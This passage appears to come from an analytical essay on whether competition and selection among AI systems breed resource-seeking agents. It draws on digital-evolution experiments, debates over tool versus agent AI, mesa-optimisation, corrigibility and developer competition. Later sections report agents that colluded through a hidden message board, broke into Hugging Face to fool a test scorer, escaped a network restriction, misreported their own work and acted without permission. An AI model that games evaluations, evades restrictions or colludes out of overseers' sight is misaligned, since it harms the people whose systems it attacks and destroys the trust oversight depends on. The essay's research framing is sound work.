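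The population would also need to be larger than 20. Suppose that agents pass on their prompts unchanged and that the researchers are 20% more likely to copy an agent that reserves time. In a standard model, in which the researchers copy one agent at a time and remove another at random, a single such agent among 20 would take over the population in 17% of runs. If reserving made no difference, it would do so in 5%. Ten runs would be too few to distinguish these rates reliably. With 200 agents, ten of which reserve time at the start, agents that reserve time would take over in 84% of runs with the 20% advantage and 5% without it.

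The last step would be to find out why the evolved agents reserve time. The researchers could read the prompts and the agents' written reasoning, but if an agent never mentions an advantage there, that is only weak evidence that it didn't consider one. A stronger test would be to take the agents out of the market and tell them that any time they reserve will expire unused when they submit their answer. If the evolved agents kept reserving time while agents from the neutral runs did not, the experiment would have produced resource acquisition that no agent had reasoned its way to.

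## Whether selection turns systems without goals into resource seekers

Selection could spread a tendency to reserve computing time through a population of AI systems. Warnings about evolving AI often go further, and they tend to merge three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a population can behave as if it were pursuing resources even though none of its members is. The second is that competition favours goal-directed designs over tools that only answer questions. The third is that selection gives individual systems goals of their own.

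Suppose an online shop sets its prices with a program that, every hour, looks up the lowest price any rival charges for a product and charges 1% less, but never less than 5% above cost. The program predicts nothing and keeps no records. Low prices attract customers, so the shop's sales grow by 5% a month while its rivals' sales stay level. If the shop starts with a tenth of the market, it has half after about 45 months. The owner keeps the program because her share is rising, and she installs it in every new branch. An observer could describe the program as trying to capture the market.

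That description fails once a rival installs the same program. Suppose a product costs both shops $60 and sells for $100. The programs take turns undercutting every hour, and after 46 cuts, or about two days, both charge $63. Neither shop gains customers from the other, and both have lost most of their profit. A program that pursued market share or profit would have a reason to try something else, but these two stay at $63 because their rule refers to neither goal.

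### Programs that compete for processor time

The biologist Thomas Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs this simple could evolve. Ray (1991) described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, and Müller and colleagues cite it as an example of an ecosystem. Processor time and memory were scarce. Tierra gave each program a small slice of processor time in turn, and its memory held 60,000 instructions. When the memory was 80% full, Tierra started deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors. It also occasionally flipped bits at random, so copies sometimes differed from their originals.

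Ray wrote only the first program, which was 80 instructions long. It measured its own length, reserved a block of memory that size, copied itself there and set the copy running. After about 400,000 instructions, its descendants had filled the memory. That would take about two minutes on Ray's development laptop, which ran over 12 million Tierra instructions an hour.

Parasites usually appeared within the first few million instructions, which took well under an hour at that speed. The original program marks its end and the start of its copying routine with short patterns. One flipped bit can turn the pattern for the copying routine into the pattern for the end. A program with this error measures itself as 45 instructions long, so its offspring lack the copying routine. Tierra prevented programs from overwriting each other but let them run each other's instructions. When a 45-instruction program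 searched for a copying routine, it found a neighbour's and used that.

*Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* follows the contest between programs and parasites over about a billion instructions. Some 79-instruction programs resisted the parasites until a 51-instruction parasite got past the resistance. Programs that Ray calls hyper-parasites then appeared. When a parasite ran a hyper-parasite's copying routine, the routine replaced the location and length stored in the parasite's processor with the hyper-parasite's own instead of returning control to the parasite. From then on, that processor made copies of the hyper-parasite.

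The hyper-parasites spread because they gained processor time that Tierra had assigned to other programs. No program in Tierra could reason about this advantage. This result comes closer to showing that resource acquisition can evolve without reasoning than any of the experiments with language models do, though programs in Tierra can use processor time only to copy themselves.

Tierra also shows the limits of describing a population as if it had a goal. A parasite can reproduce only by using a neighbour's copying routine. The hyper-parasites drove the parasites extinct and so lost the processors they had been taking over, whereas a planner that wanted processor time would have kept some parasites alive.

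How much memory each program occupied depended on Ray's rule for dividing computing time. Equal slices favour short programs, which finish copying sooner. When he gave longer programs more time per instruction, programs grew, reaching more than 23,000 instructions in one run. An operator who divides computing power among AI systems has similar influence over how much each system uses.

Avida, a related system, gives the experimenter more direct influence. A program in Avida gets extra running time for performing additional calculations, as Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues explain in *Computational Life* (2024). An operator who gives more computing power to assistants that bring in revenue applies the same kind of rule.

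### Replicators from random code

Tierra and Avida both start from a hand-written program that can already copy itself, whereas *Computational Life* started from random code. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues filled a computer's memory with 131,072 strings of 64 random bytes each and treated every string as a program. Only 10 of the 256 possible bytes were instructions, such as "copy this byte there" or "repeat". In each round, or epoch, the computer joined random pairs of strings, ran each pair as one program and separated the halves. It never added, removed or scored strings. Space was scarce because a program could multiply only by writing over other strings.

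In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 epochs. In one run the researchers traced in detail, the first self-copying program formed around epoch 2,355. Once such a program exists, it spreads quickly. If it doubled every epoch, it would fill half the memory in 16 epochs.

The researchers tested whether replicators were already present in the random starting code. Only 3 of 1,000 runs showed a takeover within 128 epochs, so this could explain few of the cases. When they planted a working replicator at the start, it took over in only 22% of runs, because other programs often destroy a new replicator before it can multiply. Takeovers were about as common without random mutation. The researchers concluded that replicators arise mostly because programs rewrite one another.

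A follow-up by the same Google team weakens that conclusion. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), in *BFF*, tested directly whether each program could copy itself instead of waiting for a takeover. When programs rewrote one another, the first replicator appeared after an average of 5 million tested programs. With strings of uniformly random bytes, it took 29 million. But the average for random strings fell to 450,000 when half the bytes in each string were instructions, and to 94,000 when the researchers also made the number 64 more common, which helps a program find the matching position in its neighbour.

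Replicators can therefore appear without interaction, and in this system interaction isn't an especially good way of finding them. They do need it to spread, since a process that changes each string separately gives no string a way to multiply. When Knierim and colleagues also blocked copying steps that joined pieces of code into more complex ones, replicators still appeared but no longer took over. The arithmetic market's neutral runs similarly showed that prompts improved partly through rewriting.

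In some environments, selection cannot begin because programs that copy themselves are too unlikely to arise by chance. SUBLEQ is a programming language with a single instruction, and the shortest replicator that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues could write in it was 60 bytes long. None arose from random SUBLEQ code after billions of executions, although a planted one often took over quickly. Ray worried that evolution would also be difficult on real computers, because almost any random change breaks their programs. He designed Tierra's language to tolerate changes, and he ran it only on a simulated computer, partly because programs evolving on a real one might become viruses that were hard to eradicate.

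These experiments show that a population can take over processor time or memory without any member having a goal. They don't show how likely this is among AI systems, which usually need a person's decision or a great deal of hardware to be copied. They also give no reason to expect that such a population would find new ways to get resources, as a planner would, when the old ones stop working.

### Whether competition favours agents over tools

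The essayist Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that people will replace tools with agents. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could stay in "tool mode". A tool works out which action would score best and shows the result to a person, as Google Maps does with routes. An agent also carries out that action.

By this definition, the pricing program is a tool if a clerk approves each price and an agent if it posts prices itself. It has no goals in either case. So competition could remove people from decisions without producing systems that choose actions for their outcomes, and evidence that people are being removed is only weak evidence that such systems are emerging.

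Gwern's economic argument is mostly about why owners would remove people from automated work. Suppose a pricing program takes five minutes to work out a price and a clerk takes five minutes to approve it. Even an infinitely fast program would only halve the total time. By Amdahl's law, the slowest step limits the gain from speeding up the others. As the program gets faster, the clerk accounts for more of the delay, and the owner gains more by removing the approval step. In chess tournaments where people played with a computer's help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves. According to Gwern, by about 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

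Chess programs and high-speed trading programs act within narrow limits, and their owners can measure the results exactly. These examples support the claim that competition removes people from tasks where speed matters and good performance is easy to recognise, but they provide little evidence about whether firms are willing to give a system broad goals and many ways to pursue them.

Gwern also argues that acting makes a system better at learning. A shop that has always charged $100 for a product doesn't know how many it would sell at $110. A program that can only analyse the shop's records can't find out, but one that controls the price can charge $110 for a day. Similarly, a system can learn faster if it chooses which data to study, how long to compute and which experiments to run. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always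 just answer questions. The proof assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and enough time to benefit from its experiments.

A tool can still suggest the one-day trial at $110 and leave the decision to the owner, who then loses only the time it takes to approve it. That loss is small if the shop runs one trial a month, and large if it could run thousands a day. The advantage agents have in learning should therefore vary widely between businesses.

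Gwern grants that legal rules, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters could slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the pressure towards them to remain. Counting the firms that use agents is not enough to test this. A firm may adopt an agent because it came bundled with other software, and a competitor that kept its clerks may grow just as fast. An investigator would have to compare similar firms to see whether those whose systems act without approval gain market share. They would also need to know how much authority the systems have, since a firm counts as an adopter whether its agent arranges meetings or controls the bank account.

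People might also turn a tool into an agent by following its advice. *Tools want to become agents* describes a tool that is asked for the best plan to reach a goal using its controller's resources. Those resources include the tool itself, which may be better at the work than anything else the controller has. For example, if a shop owner asks a pricing program how to keep prices competitive, the best plan might be to let the program post prices without approval. The owner makes the change by accepting the plan, so the program doesn't need to want anything.

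### Keeping decisions with people

Drexler, whose 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence* described advanced AI as many separate services, thinks systems can become very capable without becoming independent agents. In an AI Prospects essay, he says that current systems have "responsive agency", meaning that they apply their abilities when someone gives them a task or role. For large projects, he proposes that some systems draft alternative plans and others assess them. People would then choose a plan, further systems would carry it out with limited authority and money, and others would monitor the results. He argues that greater intelligence would be an advantage in each of these roles.

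Part of Gwern's economic argument doesn't apply to this arrangement, because people needn't approve every action. If a clerk takes five minutes to approve each price, 10,000 price changes take 833 hours. If a manager instead spends an hour a month setting limits, and the program makes that month's 10,000 changes within them, she spends about a third of a second per change. But she checks only the limits, so a harmful price within them would go through.

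Drexler also argues that he needs to show only that some capable designs remain steerable, while his opponents must show that every sufficiently capable system becomes dangerous. This is a fair point about which designs are possible, but Gwern asks which designs firms will keep, and a safe design can work well and still lose to a faster one. Drexler himself lists profit maximisation by companies among the conditions that could produce systems pursuing goals of their own.

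Yoshua Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose a more restricted kind of system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world without acting to change it. One part would generate theories that explain the available data. Another would answer questions by estimating probabilities, taking into account its uncertainty about which theory is right. People could use it to speed up research, to block an agent's proposed actions when they are too likely to cause harm, and to help build more capable AI safely.

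Even a system that only answers questions can change events, as when a forecast about an election influences voters. Bengio and colleagues therefore suggest asking for predictions about an imagined world in which the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no effect. They also want to train it towards a single correct solution, the right probabilities given the data, so that more computing power would bring it closer to them. By contrast, they expect agents to become more dangerous with more computing power.

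The proposal is a research plan, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next to achieve a goal, acting on the answer and reporting the result. For example, a shop owner could ask each hour which price would most increase her market share, post that price and enter the sales. Software could do the same without her. Bengio and colleagues want technical safeguards, security measures and laws to prevent such uses.

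They also agree with much of Gwern's economic argument. They write that competition between companies and between countries is selecting for more agentic and autonomous AI, and they see global coordination as the only way out. They hope countries will find it easier to agree on limits if many of AI's benefits are available without agents. A Scientist AI that checks agents avoids some of this competition, because a firm could use one without giving up its agent. The firm would still have to run the checks and would lose the benefit of any useful actions they blocked.

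There is a strong case that competition reduces human approval where delay is expensive and results are easy to measure. The case that it favours systems with broad goals is weaker, because a firm can often get most of the benefit from a system with narrow limits.

### How selection could produce a system that plans

Gwern's and Bengio's arguments concern goal-directed designs that people choose. Selection might also give a system a goal when nobody intended it to have one. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish between what a system has been optimised to do and what it optimises for. A bottle cap has been optimised to keep water in a bottle, because a person searched for a design that would, but the cap itself doesn't search for anything. By the paper's definition, a system is an optimiser only if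 it searches internally through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it.

The one-rule pricing program resembles the bottle cap in that the optimiser is outside it. The optimiser is the owner, who compares programs by market share, and nothing in the program represents market share.

Biologists draw a similar distinction between carrying out an adaptation and pursuing fitness. A plant responds in ways that helped its ancestors reproduce, without trying to achieve anything. People do plan and pursue goals, but few aim to spread their genes, and many choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues use human evolution as an illustration, but warn that the comparison won't survive close scrutiny. It does show that selection can produce creatures with goals, and that those goals can differ from what selection rewarded.

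Hubinger and colleagues also ask when training would favour a system that searches for itself. Suppose a developer can spend a fixed amount of effort, P, on training a pricing program for N different markets, each of which needs its own pricing method. The developer can tune the program for every market in advance, which divides the effort N ways. Or the developer can spend some of it on producing a program that searches for a good price whenever it meets a market. If the program does an amount of search x, and producing such a program costs f(x), the total effort behind each pricing decision is

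(P − f(x)) / N + x

The paper measures effort in bits, where one bit is enough to halve the set of candidate methods. It leaves f unspecified. If P is 10,000 and f(x) is x², the best choices are as follows:

| Number of markets | Best amount of search by the program | Total effort per market | Total without any search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
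| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 10 |

With 10 markets, search adds almost nothing, so the developer may as well supply a list of rules. With 1,000 markets, search makes the total ten times as large. Selection should therefore favour programs that work out their own answers when situations vary widely. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Real markets have enough in common for one rule to work in many of them.

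Other conditions also affect whether training produces a program that searches. Limiting the program's size makes search more attractive, because a general method can take less space than a long list of rules. Limiting its running time has the opposite effect. Memory that lasts from one decision to the next makes search easier. A need to predict people may also make it easier, since a system that can model someone else's planning may be able to use the same machinery for its own. Training also has to reach the searching program through small improvements, which is hard if a partial planning method works no better than none.

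In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimisation mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time. They argued from theory, without experiments. They also noted that it would be hard to tell whether a given model was an optimiser, because researchers had no precise definition of one and little ability to inspect neural networks. Language models that write out and compare plans are searching in a loose sense, but the text they write doesn't establish that an objective inside the model guides the choice.

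### From planning to resources

A program that plans might still pursue the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to find doors in mazes where every door is red. It may learn to look for doors or for red things, since either would work equally well in training. In a maze with blue doors and red objects, it might go to the red objects.

The pricing program could go wrong in the same way. Suppose a developer trains a neural network on shops whose customers all use a price-comparison website, and keeps the versions that gain the most market share. In those shops, appearing at the top of the website's list and gaining customers always go together, so a network that searches for prices that put the shop at the top would score as well as one that searches for prices that bring in customers. If the first network were installed in a shop that takes most of its orders by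 telephone, it would cut prices to reach the top of a list that few of the shop's customers read. Selection for market share would then have produced a system whose goal is to top the list, not to gain market share.

Such a system might still not seek resources. Bengio and colleagues call the actions open to a system its "affordances", and the pricing network's only action is to set a price. However well it plans, it cannot rent a server. If the owner also lets it spend the advertising budget and buy computing power, buying more computing power becomes one of the plans it can compare. It would choose that plan only if doing so served its objective better than the alternatives, and the same condition applies to any single goal-directed agent.

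Selection therefore produces a resource seeker only if the tasks are varied, the system searches, resources would serve its objective, and it has permission or opportunity to obtain them. Selection for market share directly favours varied tasks and search only where simple rules perform badly. The owner may supply the other two conditions without any selection, by telling a language-model agent to increase her market share and giving it an account to spend from. The agent's goal then comes from her instructions, and selection affects only how many other shops adopt the same arrangement.

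To find out whether her program follows a rule or makes plans, the owner could test it in a situation that never arose under the old rule. If a rival listed a $100 product for $1 by mistake, the one-rule program would cut its price to $63 within the hour. A program that searched for profitable prices might predict that the rival would soon run out of stock, and keep charging $100.

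## Copying, variation and competition among AI systems in use

The shop's pricing program spread because the owner kept it and installed it in new branches. For AI systems in ordinary use, public records show in detail how people derive new models from old ones, but much less about which systems operators expand or retire, and why.

### Family trees of public models

Hugging Face is a website where developers publish AI models for others to download and modify. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) traced how the 1.86 million models on the site descended from one another. A developer can make a new model by fine-tuning an old one (training it further on new data), compressing it to run on cheaper hardware, attaching a small add-on or merging several models. Some lines of descent run to nearly 40 generations.

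Some models have far more descendants than others. One language model from IBM had 18 direct descendants, of which 5 were fine-tuned and the rest compressed. Only two of the 18, both fine-tuned, had descendants of their own, and these make up the other 128 models in the family.

To measure heredity, Laufer and colleagues compared the labels that describe each model, such as its licence, languages and task. Models from the same family resembled each other more than models picked at random did, so the population meets Godfrey-Smith's undemanding test of heredity. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other more than either resembled the parent, which random copying errors would not produce. If a model has ten features and each copy changes one at random, parent and copy share nine features, while two copies usually share only eight. If every developer instead makes the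 same change, such as reducing the listed languages to English, the copies share all ten features with each other and nine with the parent.

Developers tend to make the same changes when they fine-tune a model. About 15% of fine-tuned models had a different licence from their parent, and 23% had a different task. Licences moved from restrictive towards permissive, sometimes in apparent breach of the original terms. The languages listed for models narrowed towards English alone, and a descendant's documentation was on average about half as long as its parent's.

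Laufer and colleagues take these trends as signs that models evolve in response to pressure from the market or from developers' habits. The pressure may be real, but the trends come from comparing parents with their offspring, so they fall under the transmission term of the Price equation. If 100 models with restrictive licences each have one descendant, and 15 of the descendants switch to a permissive licence, the permissive share rises from 0% of parents to 15% of descendants, even though every parent has exactly one. Selection would require models with permissive licences to have more descendants than models with restrictive ones. Researchers could test for this with the same records, which list each model's offspring and downloads.

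The labels also describe a model's packaging more than its behaviour. Changing the licence does not change what the model does, and no label records whether a model tends to request more computing power. The trees include only descendants whose makers declared a parent, and they leave out closed models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

People also copy parts of a system other than the model, such as system prompts and "skills", which are sets of instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of task. Anyone can edit this text before reusing it, so variation and heredity arise easily. It is harder to find out whether people copy the versions that bring in more resources.

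### Who decides which systems keep running

A company that runs a model on its own servers decides how much computing power the model gets and when to retire it. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, with GPT-5. Many users objected, some because they missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. OpenAI also made GPT-5 warmer. In February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT again.

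GPT-4o regained computing power because users liked how it behaved, which could have happened without the model wanting to keep running. In that respect it resembles the assistants that suggest a further paid task. It is a weak example of selection, though, because OpenAI kept an existing model running for a while and did not develop new ones from it. The warm manner probably reached more people through the redesign of GPT-5 than through GPT-4o's continued use. OpenAI's managers could also have ignored the complaints, as they evidently felt able to do six months later.

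Customers also care about cost. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises better results on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) repeats OpenAI's claim that the new Astra beat Anthropic's strongest Fable model on a test of professional work at a fraction of the cost. This kind of competition favours models that use less computing power per task, as the market that charged for tokens did. Total consumption can still rise. If a new model uses half as many tokens per task but customers give it three times as many tasks, total token use rises by 50%.

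An agent that had to pay for its own computing power, and stopped when its money ran out, would be more like Alchian's firms, because no operator would need to compare it with others. The agents that went bankrupt in Pilgrim and colleagues' experimental market faced this rule. There is no reliable evidence of a population of such agents in ordinary use. Confirming one would require checking the agents' accounts to see who paid the bills, because a creator who tops up an agent's account whenever it runs low decides which agents survive.

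### Copying without an operator

An ecosystem scenario requires systems that spread without anyone's permission. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured a rise in the success rate for such abilities from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The institute saw no models try to replicate spontaneously. In other controlled tests, models have tried to copy themselves, but usually when something specific in the situation prompted it.

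Evidence about what would happen outside a test is much weaker. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) grades 19 studies by how well each measured what it claimed to measure. Only two dealt with autonomous replication, and their results pointed in opposite directions, so the review rates the evidence "speculative". That grade describes the quality of the evidence and does not mean the risk is small. The review covers systems available up to mid-2025, which newer ones have surpassed, and it notes that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities under realistic conditions.

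The growth of a lineage of AI systems that copy themselves depends as much on how quickly people find and remove copies as on the systems' ability to make them, so a success rate on a copying test doesn't give the growth rate by itself. Suppose each copy gets one chance to make another before someone shuts it down, and succeeds 60% of the time. The first system and all its descendants would then number 2.5 on average, and the lineage would die out. With two such chances each, a copy would leave 1.2 successors on average, and the expected number of copies would grow by 20% per generation.

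### Competition between developers

Selection also acts on developers if cautious ones lose customers and investment to the rest. Hendrycks expects this to gradually make developers less cautious. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor.

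That change fits the result Hendrycks predicted, but it came about through foresight. Anthropic's managers considered what their rivals might do and changed the policy themselves, as Bostrom's or Carlsmith's goal-directed agent might. A less cautious firm had not driven the company out of the market. Competition between firms can therefore remove a safeguard long before any firm fails.

From July to September 2026, by contrast, developers slowed or paused some of their work. After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, OpenAI paused much of its model development for two weeks, the journalist Deepa Seetharaman reported. In August it slowed work on its next model, Astra, because it could not rule out that the model had critical hacking abilities. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called this possibly the first public case of a leading developer slowing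 a model over cyber concerns. In September an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run about two and a half hours after its monitoring system raised the alarm, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. It then suspended training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

At the end of that month OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond what users had authorised. Earlier in the month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, had both called for slower development.

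GPT-6.1 Astra may illustrate a correlated trait. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had become less likely to give up before finishing a task, but more likely to continue without asking permission. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the two were hard to balance. If these traits usually go together, customers who choose the agents that finish the most tasks will also spread agents that act without permission, unless developers hold those agents back. This one case isn't enough to establish that the traits usually go together, because OpenAI may have changed many other things between versions.

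It is also unclear how much the restraint cost OpenAI. Few businesses want an agent that misreports its own work, so holding one back may protect sales. If the market punishes disobedience, as Boudry argues, OpenAI would be expected to make the same decision for commercial reasons. A better test of whether safety can withstand competition would be a case where a developer holds back a model customers want while rivals keep selling theirs.

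Short pauses need not put a developer far behind. Suppose two developers of equal size both grow by 10% a month, and one stops growing for half a month. It ends up about 5% smaller than the other. If it pauses like this every year for ten years, its share of their combined business falls from 50% to 38%. This kind of selection would take years to remove the cautious firm, although missing a contract or funding round could do the firm far more harm than the lost growth.

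OpenAI soon resumed training, after cutting off the models' internet access, and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, less than two months after shelving GPT-6.1. Bloomberg noted that the release came days before Anthropic's stock market debut. The blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's safety assessment, which found that the new models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Poor reporting to users was one of Jain's reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The model OpenAI released instead was therefore still worse, in a related respect, than the one already on sale.

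### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents gained access to other people's computers on a large scale. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the evidence on OpenAI's premises. Their account is in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

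OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The test's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks cannot be solved as intended, and agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 found that they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, and they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly hoping to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

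Much of this looks like instrumental reasoning. An AI tool sorted the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time by motive, allowing several motives per agent. It classified 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 66 as having a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. The investigators did not have time to check the sorting in detail. Some agents considered the value of general abilities directly, and one judged that such abilities could be useful to its "peer community". Gaining control of infrastructure and credentials is resource acquisition, and here agents sought it as a means to finishing a task.

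The agents often reasoned poorly. They had worked out how to generate the secret codes they had to submit, but believed the scorer would read their records and reject any code obtained by cheating. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the codes. Many also had no clear idea how breaking into Hugging Face would help. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board at the time joined in, some with little deliberation. A theory in which each agent only works out the best plan for its own goal fits this less well than one in which agents also go along with a group.

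Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. One researcher suggested that they did this because OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain situations. That explanation is simpler than selection for traits that help the group, which a reader might infer from the lineage argument in *Alignment by Socialization*. The July events also included no generations in which more helpful groups left more copies.

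The attack is therefore evidence about reasoning and cooperation among agents, but it is not evidence of selection, because nobody made more copies of the agents that gained the most access. About 95% of the agents involved ran on the same research model, so differences in what they did came largely from their tasks, their budgets and the messages they read. Agents also did not need to inherit a message board to start using one. OpenAI had erased an earlier board on 6 July, but agents that started running late on 7 July were leaving each other messages by the following afternoon.

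Selection could still have played a part earlier, during training. OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned message boards in training from May onwards. If agents that did so got higher scores, training may have reinforced the behaviour in the research model that most of the July agents shared. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate how the behaviour arose. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigations of such incidents to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, which would settle whether selection played a part.

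Ideas spread between agents by imitation. On 9 July one agent set up a personal mailbox on the board, but nobody used it. Hours later another agent, probably without knowing of the first mailbox, set up its own because the main list had become too crowded. Other agents used this one, and later agents copied the arrangement. The investigators counted 19,504 messages using mailboxes by 13 July. The conventions varied, agents copied them and some spread further than others, so they come close to meeting Lewontin's conditions. But agents adopted a convention because they judged it useful, and the successful conventions did not give rise to more agents.

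### Selection, redesign and imitation in the same figures

When a trait becomes more common among AI systems in use, market figures alone cannot show why. Suppose there are 1,000 assistants, and 100 have a habit of requesting extra computing power. A year later there are 2,000 assistants, and 600 have the habit. Either of these histories would produce that result:

| What happened during the year | With the habit, descended from the original 100 | With the habit, descended from the other 900 | Total with the habit |
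|---|---|---|---|
| Operators copied the original 100 more often | 600 | 0 | 600 |
| All assistants were equally successful, but developers added the habit to some of the others | 200 | 400 | 600 |

The habit's share rises from 10% to 30% in both cases, entirely through selection in one and entirely through transmission in the other. Distinguishing the two cases requires records of ancestry.

Knowing the assistants' ancestry does not fully explain how the habit spread. If developers added it, they may have arrived at it independently or copied a successful rival. Timing and incidental details would help to distinguish these. For example, a developer who also reproduced an odd phrase from the original prompt probably copied the habit. If operators favoured the original 100, they may have done so because of the habit or because those assistants were cheaper. Human choice plays a part in all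 of these cases, since a person may decide which assistants to copy, what to add and whom to imitate.

Hugging Face's family trees trace the ancestry of many models but contain almost no information on how the models behave. Operators can see how their own assistants behave, how much each earns and which version came from which. They rarely publish those records, so outsiders can establish that systems vary and that people copy them, but not how often people copy a system because it gains more resources.

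## Safety measures built into each system

Outsiders can rarely see which AI systems an operator copies, but a developer can build safeguards into a system before anyone copies it. Most safety research takes this approach. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the vast majority of safety research concerns a single system, often one that serves a single person. The main measures are aligned goals, corrigibility, myopia, penalties on impact and testing before release. Each can restrain an agent whose own reasoning leads it to seek resources. They do much less when agents gain resources through selection, unless every agent has the safeguard and every copy keeps it.

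### Aligned goals

Hammond and colleagues call a system aligned if it acts on the values and preferences of its principal, the person or organisation it works for. A company's route planner, if aligned, would still work out that more servers would shorten its routes. But it would also take into account the company's budget and the company's other uses for the servers, and would rent them only if the company would want it to.

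When principals compete, their aligned agents compete on their behalf. Hammond and colleagues warn that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can together produce disastrous results. The two pricing programs that undercut each other did what their owners had asked, and both owners lost most of their profit. *Worse Together* (2026) reports that giving each user a separate agent can already make a group's results worse. A team lead can help coordinate the agents, but unplanned systems may not have a lead.

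Even when every agent is perfectly aligned with its owner, selection can act on differences between the owners. Suppose 100 owners start with equal resources. Ten want to expand, so they reinvest everything and grow by 10% a round. The other 90 also want an income from their businesses, so they grow by only 5%. After 48 rounds, the ten will hold just over half of all resources, although every agent did exactly what its owner wanted.

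Aligned agents would help if the owners wanted to limit the race, because the agents would keep to any limits their owners accepted. Hammond and colleagues think few real situations are purely zero-sum, with one side gaining only what the other loses. They want more research on agents that can reach agreements for the people they represent. In this example, though, the ten expanding owners would have little reason to sign one.

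### Corrigibility

A corrigible agent lets authorised people correct it or switch it off, whether or not it shares its principal's values. If the route planner rents too many servers, the company can tell it to give them back. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes corrigibility from submissiveness, which means following anyone's instructions, including malicious ones. According to the paper, designing agents that defer to legitimate authority but still refuse to take part in misuse is an unsolved problem.

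One proposed way to make agents corrigible is to leave them uncertain about what people want. Suppose an agent thinks its plan has a 60% chance of being worth 10 units to people and a 40% chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting at once is worth 2 units on average. If the agent waits, and people stop the plan whenever it is bad, the average is 6. For an agent that is 99% sure its plan is good, waiting is worth 9.9 units and acting at once is worth 9.8. If waiting reduces the plan's value by half a unit, that agent does better to go ahead without asking. So an agent becomes less willing to defer as it grows more confident.

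*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) extends this approach to several agents. In one version, based on a cybersecurity defender facing an adversary, only one agent has to be corrigible. The analysis leaves open how the result would change if the agents learned over time, and it does not cover copying.

Corrigible agents may still gather resources. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (2025) imagines an agent whose overriding aim is to keep its principal able to correct it, and treats low-impact work to accumulate resources as compatible with this kind of corrigibility. In one example, the agent is looking for ways to make money when it discovers that rice flour is a cheap and effective treatment for stomach ulcers. It records the discovery in its journal but does not tell the principal, because it sees no profit in it and does not value helping the sick. The paper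 also accepts that such agents will sometimes act immorally if their principal directs them to.

A corrigible agent does what its owner wants, and its owner may be competing for resources. The operator of the 1,000 assistants could tell the 100 that suggest further paid tasks to stop, and they would. But the operator would lose revenue, and until it gives that order, their corrigibility does not slow their spread through selection.

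Corrigibility does keep that order available, which matters if operators later agree on limits or a government imposes them. In a breeder scenario, people can change the selection criteria, and corrigible systems make that change easier. A regulator would still have to act through the operators unless the agents also accepted its corrections. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* notes that deciding whose interests come first when principals disagree is partly a governance question that technical work alone can't settle.

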